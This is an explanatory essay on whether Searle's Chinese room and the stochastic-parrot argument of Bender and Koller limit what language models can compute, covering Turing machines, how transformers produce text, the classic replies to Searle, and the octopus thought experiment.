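# Do the Chinese room and stochastic-parrot arguments limit what language models can compute?

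## What it means to say that a language model computes something

A language model is a computer system that calculates how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way. People disagree about whether such a system understands what it writes. The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980, with a thought experiment called the Chinese room, that running a program is never enough for understanding. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors argued in 2020 and 2021 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, and called such systems "stochastic parrots". Many people take these arguments to show also that language models can only repeat their training data and so will never be able to do some tasks. Computer scientists have proved that transformers, the neural networks behind present language models,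 can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Some other computer scientists reply that the proofs do not describe the models people actually use.

Much of this turns on the word "compute", which has an exact meaning in mathematics.

### Functions, algorithms and Turing machines

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with an output. Addition, for example, pairs 3 and 4 with 7. The function does not specify how to get from the inputs to the output. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for producing the right output from any input. One function usually has many algorithms. A child who counts on her fingers and a child who carries digits in columns use different algorithms for addition.

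In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the British mathematician Alan Turing set out to prove that no algorithm could decide, for every statement in a standard system of logic, whether the statement is provable. He needed a precise account of what algorithms can do, so he compared a person doing sums on paper to a very simple machine, now called a Turing machine. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions, now called states, and an endless tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current state and the scanned symbol determine what it does next, which can include writing or erasing a symbol, moving one square left or right, and changing state.

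One of Turing's own examples has a single state and three rules:

- If the square is blank, print 0.
- If the square holds 0, move two squares to the right and print 1.
- If the square holds 1, move two squares to the right and print 0.

On a blank tape this machine prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, on every other square. (Turing kept the squares in between for rough notes. If each rule may shift the tape by only one square, the same job takes four states.)

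The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a slightly more complex machine that adds two numbers. It writes the number n as a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111, with a 0 between them. The machine erases the first 1, moves right until it reaches the 0, changes that to a 1, then goes back and erases another 1 from the left end. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7. The machine's rules refer only to marks and positions, and the people who use it supply the convention that the marks stand for numbers.

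Each of these machines does one job. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the job of any other. Its tape holds a description of the other machine's rules and a record of that machine's tape and state. The universal machine finds the rule that applies, updates the record, and repeats. One fixed set of rules can therefore compute whatever any Turing machine computes, if the right description is on the tape. Ordinary computers work on the same principle, with a program stored in memory instead of a description on a tape. A system is called Turing-complete, or universal, if it can compute anything a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Since the 1950s logicians have found some quite small universal machines, so universality does not require elaborate machinery.

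According to the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could work out by an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) says a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives the result after finitely many steps, can be carried out by a human being with pencil and paper, and demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person. The last condition means that a person can follow any such method by rote, as the man in Searle's room does. The claim is a thesis and not a theorem because, as Harvey Mudd College's course notes *Turing Machines* explain, nobody can prove it without first formally defining what counts as a realistic model of computation. The evidence for it is that the many other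 models people have proposed all turned out to be no more powerful than Turing machines.

Some functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine. Turing proved, for example, that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. If the Church-Turing thesis is true, this limit applies to all computers and is not specific to language models. The definition of computability also allows unlimited tape and time, so some functions count as computable even though computing them would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

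### How a language model produces text

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After "So long and thanks for", a toy model with a four-word vocabulary might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

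The simplest language models estimate the probability of the next word by counting. Suppose we want the probability that "blue" follows "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". We could search a huge collection of text for that phrase and count how often "blue" comes next. But Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *N-gram Language Models* that even the entire web is too small for such counts, because people keep writing new sentences. An n-gram model therefore uses only the last few words. The two-word version divides the number of times "beautifully blue" occurs by the number of times "beautifully" occurs. It doesn't use the earlier words, so it would give "blue" the same probability after "The soprano sang so beautifully". A large language model uses all eight words of the Walden Pond text, so its prediction can depend on what the sentence is about.

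Even an n-gram model can produce sentences that its training text does not contain. Jurafsky and Martin use a training text of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". A bigram model trained on these can produce "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham", since every pair of neighbouring words in it appears in the training text. The model gives this new sentence a probability of 1/18, because a third of the training sentences start with "Sam", "I" follows "Sam" half the time, "do" follows "I" a third of the time, and each word from "do" onwards has only one possible successor.

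Current language models use a transformer instead of the table of counts. A transformer is a kind of neural network, which is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what each unit does. Transformers are built on an operation called attention, which lets the calculation at one position in the text draw on other positions. One such model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights.

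To get the next token, the software splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. These lists pass through the layers of the network. The network then outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. This whole process is a single forward pass, and it yields one next token.

The software still has to choose that token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one, so the same text always leads to the same continuation. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. The software divides each score by the temperature, raises e to that power, and divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Large Language Models* (2026),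 "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 100, the four words are about equally likely.

Then the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the network produces a special token that marks the end. The weights stay the same throughout. Later passes can use results from earlier ones only through the text, so it helps to let a model write out intermediate steps before its answer, a technique called chain of thought. For example, when asked for 101 × 101, a model can write down partial results and use them in later passes.

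A network can read only a fixed maximum amount of text in one pass. This limit is its context window, which in current models is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. When the text is longer than the window, something outside the network has to select which parts go in. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, call this the context manager, and they describe a model in use as a system of three fixed parts: the transformer, the rule for choosing a token, and the context manager. Some context managers replace older text with a summary. Others move text into outside storage and fetch it when it is needed. Many systems also let the model call other programs. For example, the model writes a command for a calculator, and the software runs the calculator and adds the result to the text.

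The weights come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the software runs the network on existing text, mostly from the web, and checks the probability it gave at each position to the token that came next. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.44 for the right token gives an error of about 0.8, and a probability of 0.08 gives about 2.5. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses examples of instructions with suitable responses, and the second uses pairs of responses, one of which people or other models preferred. Developers now usually add a stage of training by reward, in which the model attempts problems, such as those in mathematics, whose answers a program can check. This training makes responses that reach a correct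 answer more probable, whether or not they match text that somebody wrote.

### Three questions about one system

Someone who asks whether a language model can "really" add may have any of three things in mind:

1. Which input-output functions can the system produce?
2. By what process does it produce them?
3. Does it understand what it is doing?

The theory of computability deals with what can be computed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the Church-Turing thesis concerns this question and leaves open how the computation is done.

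Whether a system gives correct answers, how it produces them, and whether it understands them are separate questions, as a pocket calculator shows. If you enter 47 × 68, it displays 3196, which is correct, though hardly anyone believes that the calculator understands multiplication. An ordinary calculator runs a procedure on the digits, but a different one could store all 10,000 products of the whole numbers from 0 to 99 in a lookup table and compute nothing. Within that range, nobody could tell the two apart from the display. A mathematician understands multiplication very well but may still get the product of two eight-digit numbers wrong.

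The three questions can still bear on each other. A lookup table for all pairs of numbers of up to eight digits would need 10 quadrillion entries, so a pocket calculator that gets those products right is almost certainly running a procedure. The calculator shows that arithmetic does not require understanding, but whether open conversation or scientific research does is a harder question, and people who agree about calculators disagree about it.

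### What a transformer could compute, what it has learned, and what it does in use

Even the first question is ambiguous when the system is a transformer. Take the question whether transformers can add numbers of any length.

Saying that a language model can compute something may mean that a transformer would compute it with some setting of its weights. This is a claim about expressive power, and universality proofs establish claims of this kind. *Transformers with intermediate steps*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, proves that for any Turing machine there exists a transformer that simulates it step by step. The proof constructs the weights by hand, without any training.

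The question may also be about learnability, which is whether training on a feasible amount of data will find weights that compute the function. A transformer might be able to express the schoolbook method of addition, while training arrives at weights that work for short numbers and fail on long ones. Cui and colleagues make this point about universality in general, arguing that a proof that a function is computable does not show whether a model can acquire the solution or use it reliably.

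A deployed language model has fixed weights, a finite context window and internal numbers rounded to a fixed precision. Cui and colleagues observe that many of the proofs about what language models can compute let the window or the precision grow with the length of the input. In their view, such a proof describes a family of models, with a bigger one for each longer input, whereas users have a single model for inputs of every length.

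A trained model's failure at a task does not by itself show that transformers cannot do it. If a model gets twenty-digit sums wrong, training may have produced poor weights, or the user may have left it no room to write out intermediate steps.

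## Searle's Chinese room argument

In the late 1970s Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and his colleagues wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the answer isn't in the story. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, because they contained a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants.

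Some enthusiasts claimed that such a program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. John Searle attacked both claims in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He called the view behind them "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program has a mind in the same sense that a person has one. He did not object to "weak AI", the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, for instance because a program makes a theory precise enough to test.

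### The thought experiment

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside pass in a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Then they pass in a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program.

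After a while Searle follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from those of a native speaker. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in the two languages seem equally good to them, even though he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.

Searle concluded that Schank's computer understood nothing either. In the Chinese case he is the computer, and he understands no Chinese even though he has the entire program. A better program would not help, because a person could also follow its rules without understanding Chinese. He allowed that understanding comes in degrees (his French was fair and his German worse) but put the computer's at "zero".

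The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes Searle's argument as follows. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. But Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese, so strong AI is false.

### The premises and where critics contest them

Searle later gave the argument a more general form, first in a BBC radio lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines* (1984), and then in a magazine article, *Is the brain’s mind a computer program?* (1990). It has three premises:

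1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.

It follows that running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind. "Syntax" here means the shapes of symbols and the rules for handling them, and "semantics" means what the symbols are about. A rule in a program might tell the machine to erase a 1 and move left, whatever the 1 stands for. A thought, however, is about something, such as Kansas City, and philosophers call this property "intentionality". The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, since the man in it has all the rules he needs for handling the symbols but doesn't know what they mean.

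Critics of the first premise accept that a program written on paper is purely formal, but they point out that a running program is a physical process with causes and effects. The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, wrote a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle's answer to this kind of objection was that his computer gave off heat and a humming noise, and logic did not rule out that it gave off consciousness too. But he argued that any such consciousness would come from the computer's material, which strong AI holds is irrelevant. This answer does not work against Dennett's view, which is that programming a machine changes which of its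 states lead to which others, and that this pattern of causes, in any material, is what could give something a mind.

Searle also came to doubt that computation is a physical fact. In a lecture, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he argued that anything counts as a computer if someone chooses to read its states as 0s and 1s. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. Chalmers and the philosopher Ned Block replied that the wall wasn't running WordStar, because a computer running the program would have gone into a different state if someone had pressed a different key, and this isn't true of the wall.

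Few people deny the second premise outright. Dennett comes closest, holding that attributing beliefs to people is a useful method of predicting what they will do, and that people have no further, intrinsic kind of content that a machine could lack.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic. Light is electromagnetic, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to make visible light. They suggested that our failure to notice any understanding in the room similarly tells us little about what symbol manipulation can produce. Searle thought the comparison failed because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, while 0s and 1s, considered as symbols, have none beyond triggering the next step of the program. He added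 that nothing in the symbols would make one interpretation correct, since the man in the room could read them as chess moves and someone at the window could read them as stock market predictions.

Searle called the third premise a logical truth and admitted that he had spent little time arguing for it. The premise is hard to dispute as a point about definitions. But "lightning" and "electrical discharge" also have different definitions, and lightning is an electrical discharge. A definition therefore cannot settle whether a sufficiently complex process of symbol manipulation could amount to understanding, which is what the two sides disagree about.

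### What the argument grants

Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. His argument needs this, because if the answers were worse, a believer in strong AI could reply that the program was not good enough yet. People who cite the Chinese room to show that some task is beyond language models overlook this concession.

He made the same concession about real machines in the radio lecture, where he said that computers would no doubt get much better at simulating human behaviour, but that this was irrelevant because his argument did not depend on any stage of technology. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle separated the question of whether the mind is a program from whether a computer can simulate the brain's operations. He answered no to the first and "equally obviously" yes to the second. He reasoned from the Church-Turing thesis that a computer can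 simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps, so it can simulate a brain just as it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market.

That step does not fully follow, because the thesis does not guarantee that every physical process can be described as a set of steps to follow by rote. Someone could therefore accept the thesis and still believe that brains do things no computer can simulate. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who largely agrees with Searle about the room, argues for this view from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Chalmers and others have disputed this separate argument, and the Chinese room does not support it.

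Searle argued that people confuse simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves no one drenched, he wrote, and he saw no more reason to think that a simulation of understanding understands anything. The comparison is fair if understanding is like wetness, but it doesn't extend to text. A simulated adding machine produces the same digits as a real one, and a perfect simulation of a woman writing an essay would contain every word of the essay. If a computer can simulate a brain, as Searle believed, then some program can produce any text that a person can.

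Searle denied that a device could think solely because it runs a certain program. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines that think. He also allowed that an artificial device might think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, perhaps with a different chemistry.

If, as Searle concedes, a system could use language as well as people do in every situation and still understand nothing, then no test of its language could show whether it understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that natural selection could not have favored understanding over its absence, which makes it puzzling that understanding evolved. Searle could reply that humans use understanding to produce their sentences, and that it is useful for this even if another mechanism could produce the same ones.

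### The man as a paper machine

In "Intelligent Machinery" (1948), Turing had already described a "paper machine", in which a person runs a program by hand by following a list of simple steps in ordinary language. He wrote such a program for playing chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its operator need not know the rules of chess, or even that the strings of symbols he writes down, such as "N–QB7", are moves in a game. During the Second World War, Turing had written similar instructions for the human "computers" who worked on German ciphers and did not need to know what their calculations were for.

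The man in the Chinese room follows written rules with pencil and paper, and a Turing machine is a model of a person doing that. With the right rules, enough paper and enough time, he can therefore compute whatever any Turing machine can. If no rulebook would let him answer a question, no computer could answer it either, so the argument cannot show that language models are limited in a way that other computers are not. Anyone who reads it as a limit on output also has to explain how a computer beat the world chess champion, since the man could have run that program too.

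The person in the room would be extremely slow. Dennett thinks this matters because a creature that cannot work things out in time to act on them is not intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees, arguing that the existence of beings who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we understand nothing. Either way, slowness delays the answer without changing it.

### The classic replies

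The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize all of it, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Block and the philosopher David Cole think that memorizing the program would create something like a case of multiple personality. The program might support a second mind in the same head, and we couldn't infer what that mind knows from the English speaker's ignorance. Cole asks us to imagine questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not be about Searle and would reflect tastes and memories he doesn't have, so if anyone understands the conversation, it is someone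 other than Searle.

Searle had considered a version of this idea and thought it absurd. He argued that the supposed Chinese subsystem has only the information that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". The only reason to say it understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. By the same standard, he said, his stomach would understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

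Searle's failure to understand Chinese is evidence about the whole system only if any understanding in the system would have to show up in his awareness, and he gives no independent reason to believe that. His critics have shown that the thought experiment doesn't rule out understanding in the system, but they haven't shown that the system does understand.

Other critics grant that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, and propose putting it in a robot with cameras and arms. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that symbol manipulation is enough for understanding. He also thought the robot would not help, because the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. The man might move the robot's arm by handing out certain symbols and never learn that there was a robot.

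The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running the right program is not sufficient, but thought Searle had dismissed the robot reply too quickly. On many theories of meaning, a symbol is about hamburgers because hamburgers cause it in the right way. A man passing notes inside the robot's skull may be the wrong kind of causal link, but that does not show that every link is wrong. In the radio lecture, Searle held that such causes are irrelevant unless some mind represents them. The thought experiment does not establish this rival theory of meaning. Even if Fodor is right, his reply does not apply to a model that has only received text.

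Others proposed a program that simulates every nerve cell firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. They argued that if we deny that the program understands Chinese, we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replied by replacing the rulebook with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a connection between nerve cells. The man turns valves according to instructions until the right answer comes out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

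The example now relies on our feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything, rather than on what the man knows. The Churchlands note that no single neuron understands English either, though a whole brain does. Several philosophers have developed this objection by imagining a gradual change. In their example, surgeons replace one of a patient's failing neurons with an artificial one, which Searle operates by radio from his room. They then replace the other neurons one by one until none of the originals are left. By assumption, each replacement does what the old neuron did, so the patient goes on talking as before. If Searle is right, the patient stopped meaning anything by the words at some point, but it is hard to say when, or why the patient never reported the change.

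Searle agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to assume it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should drop that assumption once we learned that a program accounted for everything the robot did. So he accepted behaviour as evidence of understanding, but thought that knowledge of the mechanism could override it.

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport rejects the third premise. He has long argued that understanding is itself a kind of syntax, in which words are linked to concepts that are also symbols. On theories like his, meaning lies in the pattern of connections between a computer's states. A state could represent the kiwi because it connects to states for "bird" and "flightless", perhaps to stored pictures of kiwis, and through them to a large network of other states. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad,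 who defends Searle against the systems reply, thinks that such a network still needs to connect to the world through senses and movement.

### What changes when the rulebook is a trained network

Schank's team wrote their scripts by hand, and the programs could rarely surprise them. A language model's weights are instead set by training, and the model can produce pages of text that are new to its developers. Several writers think this undermines Searle's argument.

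Searle thought his argument also applied to neural networks. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, he imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit in a neural network. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese that none of them understands. He added that one man working step by step can carry out any computation that many units perform at once.

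This holds for transformers, because the man could have the weights on paper and do the multiplications and additions of a forward pass by hand. For a model with 405 billion weights, a single token would take him thousands of years. He could roll dice where the software draws a token at random. *We Are All Living in Searle’s Chinese Room* (2025), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, calls today's language models "Chinese Rooms made manifest" and concludes that their use of probabilities leaves the argument intact. It also makes no difference that nobody wrote the rules, because training is a program too, and the man could produce the rules by carrying it out.

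Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that language models differ from Searle's room because of what training puts into the network. A model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. On a toy map with axes for deadliness and speed, a rattlesnake might be at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model has thousands of axes, and words with related meanings end up near each other, so "shoe" is closer to "boot" than to "tree". The newsletter says that such a map connects words to meanings, whereas the manuals in Searle's room only convert one string of symbols into another. If so, Searle's claim that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics" was reasonable in 1980 but is false now.

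That is a fair description of Schank's era, but Searle said the rulebook could contain any formal program. The rules could tell him to look up a list of numbers for each symbol and compare the lists, and he would still not know which list belonged to the tiger.

Chang-Eop Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* argues that the thought experiment persuades people through its picture of a man turning the pages of a fixed book whose symbols have no systematic relation to each other. In a trained network, the symbols are systematically related. Kim cites research which found that image models and text models arrange their internal representations more similarly as they get larger and better. Kim thinks the likeliest explanation is that both reflect the structure of the world that the pictures and sentences are about. A later study found that the overall similarity shrinks considerably after a correction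 for network size, though the models still tend to place the same concepts near each other. Kim does not take this to refute Searle, since a network might track the structure of the world without understanding it, just as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. Kim concludes only that the picture of the man and his book no longer gives us a reason to feel sure that such a network understands nothing.

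Whether the map counts as semantics depends partly on how "semantics" is defined. In linguistics, "distributional semantics" is the theory that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this theory fits language models well, and that the researchers Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have applied a related theory, conceptual role semantics, to them. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, Rapaport (2025) reserves "semantics" for relations between symbols and the outside world, so he classes both theories, and the workings of language models, as syntax. But he doesn't conclude from this that models cannot understand. At bottom, a brain fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that this produces meaning. He asks whether predicting tokens could too, and leaves the question open.

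Those who side with Searle say that relations among words cannot give words meaning, however many relations there are. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a model learns patterns in what people have written about the world, and users, not the model, connect the output to the world when they read it. Human concepts are also related to each other, but people acquired them through their senses and through taking part in a shared way of life. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words mean something only if the speaker has the right kind of intentions, which language models lack, and that relations between concepts cannot make up for this.

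Many current models also take in images, so they can identify an apple in a photo. Nonzero argues that this supplies the missing connection between the word and the fruit. This is a version of the robot reply, and Searle's answer to that reply still applies, because the picture reaches the network as more numbers. Fodor's rejoinder applies too, since apples caused those numbers with no man in between. Nonzero defines understanding as processing information in broadly the way a brain does when a person understands something. By that definition, a model could already have some understanding. Searle would reject the definition, since he holds that a system could process information exactly as a brain does and still understand nothing.

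## The stochastic parrot and the argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Searle let the man in his room answer as well as a native speaker. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argue in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means and that, unlike the man's, its answers would eventually show this. The paper grew out of a Twitter dispute that, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, some people call the 2018 Semantics Megathread. Researchers were then describing models such as Google's BERT as systems that "understand" language, and Bender and Koller thought these researchers were confusing the form of language with its meaning.

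### Meaning as a link to something outside language

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression to a "communicative intent", which is what a person uses the expression to get across. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Communicative intents are about something outside language, which can be a physical object, like the window in "Open the window!", something abstract, like a bank account, or something the speaker imagines.

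An expression also has a standing meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it. A listener starts from that meaning and works out the rest from the situation. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to realize that they want you to put a hand inside your coat. Bender still emphasizes this second step. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), she gives the example of someone who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes, but denies having said anything about umbrellas.

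The form-only argument then goes as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and things outside language.
2. A language model learns only by predicting text, so its training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to work out what the expressions are connected to.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

The blogger SE Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, calls this argument circular because if we define meaning as something outside language and then observe that text is language, the conclusion follows no matter what any model does. The charge fails because the third premise doesn't follow from the definition. People often learn about things that their data do not contain, as astronomers did when they worked out from starlight what stars are made of. According to the third premise, a learner could not do something similar with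 text, and this could turn out to be false. Bender and Koller defend it mainly with thought experiments.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. It may notice that some words appear in similar contexts and can stand in for each other. It has never seen the things A and B talk about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

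One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller think it could pass for B in small talk, where a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks. The octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A mentioned ropes and nails. A may accept the answer, but Bender and Koller think she alone gives it meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't tell her anything useful.

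Bender and Koller tested the bear example on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" With a longer prompt, in which a survivalist offers advice, one of its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

The octopus in this story can't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, and it can't give good advice about bears. Bender and Koller think the first failure explains the second, but advice is text, and so is most of what people know about catapults. Gyges points out that a real octopus would hear only thousands of messages in its short life. If we imagine instead a much cleverer creature that listens to every phone call and reads every text message for a million years, our intuition that the bear would stump it is much weaker.

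Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more data would help, and said that the amount is irrelevant. They argued that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorize. A pocket calculator multiplies by following a procedure, without a list of products, and an octopus that had found procedures in the messages would not need an infinite list either.

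The prediction about advice has not held up. Gyges notes that models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult. He also cites a test in which researchers asked an early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone, how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they were stable. The model suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on them. A text-only model still cannot point to a coconut on a beach, but it has no eyes, so this tells us little about what it learned from the text.

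### Java, jumping dogs and three plus five

The paper also gives two narrower examples that don't involve the bear. In the first, a model trains on all the correct Java code on GitHub but never sees what any program does when it runs, and then someone asks it to run one. The meaning of a Java program is fairly clear, since it is a function from the program's inputs to its outputs. In the second, a model trains on English text and on photos, with nothing to connect the two, and then someone shows it a photo and asks how many dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller call these tests "ridiculous" and unfair, and say that this is their point. The models fail because the training data lack what the tests require.

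They then concede that a learner could "conceivably" get the meaning of Java from the unit tests in code on GitHub, if the learner's developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. Unit tests are small checks that a given input produces a given output. They call this "partial grounding", where grounding is whatever ties expressions to things outside language. But unit tests are text too, so "trained only on text" and "trained only on form" are not quite the same. A large scrape of the web contains a lot of similar material, such as solved exercises and tables of measurements.

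Addition is another example, and the only computation about which Bender and Koller made an explicit prediction. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to continue the words "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no answer. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

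This was false by the time they presented the paper in July 2020. That May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text. With some solved examples in the prompt, it correctly answered all the two-digit additions in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones.

Bender and Koller thought that sums require a model to interpret language "into an external world", in this case the world of arithmetic. If they were right, GPT-3's ability to add means that it learned some meaning from text, and the main conclusion of their form-only argument is wrong. They could keep that conclusion by accepting that a system can add without grasping meaning. They probably would, because they said something similar about translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admitted that if these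 became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, it would seem to contradict their conclusion. The alternative, they wrote, was that accurate translation does not require understanding.

That reply is consistent, but it lets a defender say, each time a text-only model masters a task, that the task never needed meaning. The argument then no longer predicts which tasks such models will fail. Yet Bender and Koller did make a prediction when they wrote that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test".

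Arithmetic was a bad example because the answer to a sum is also text, and people have written down many sums with their answers. By contrast, a system that cannot see a photo cannot learn how many dogs are jumping in it, however much it reads.

### How much text reveals

In 2021 the computer scientist William Merrill and his colleagues turned the third premise into a mathematical question. They studied a learner with access to assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value, such as "2 + 2 = 4". If every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent without being told what any of them stands for. If values depend on context, as the value of a variable does in a program, the task can become impossible for any algorithm. Ordinary language has many words whose meaning depends on context, such as "here"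 and "she", so this result supports Bender and Koller's argument.

In 2022 Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen lent some support to the view that text alone can teach meaning. They proved that an ideal model's probabilities can be used to work out whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Their ideal model has learned the exact probabilities of text by writers who avoid redundancy. Such writers would rarely follow "It is raining in Paris" with "It is raining in France", because the second sentence adds nothing. Real writers repeat themselves, and no real model is ideal, so the theorem shows what could be learned from text under favorable conditions.

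Both results are about relations between expressions. If knowing that "rain" refers to rain takes something beyond such relations, a learner could know every entailment in English and still have no way to find out what "rain" refers to. Whether this knowledge does take something more is a dispute about the first premise.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill think a word gets its meaning largely from how the concept behind it connects to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role semantics. Many words don't refer to anything we could point at. Gyges notes that nobody learns group theory, a branch of mathematics, by touching a symmetry, and that very few people learn what habeas corpus is by being imprisoned.

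Bender and Koller reply that similarity between words is "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". They borrow an example from Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who defended Searle against the systems reply, in which someone who knows no Chinese cannot learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. They also observe that text does not record the world faithfully. People seldom write that a dog has four legs, so the phrase "four-legged dog" is rare even though most dogs have four legs. They say the slogan "meaning is use" refers to people using language with each other, not to how words are distributed in a collection of text.

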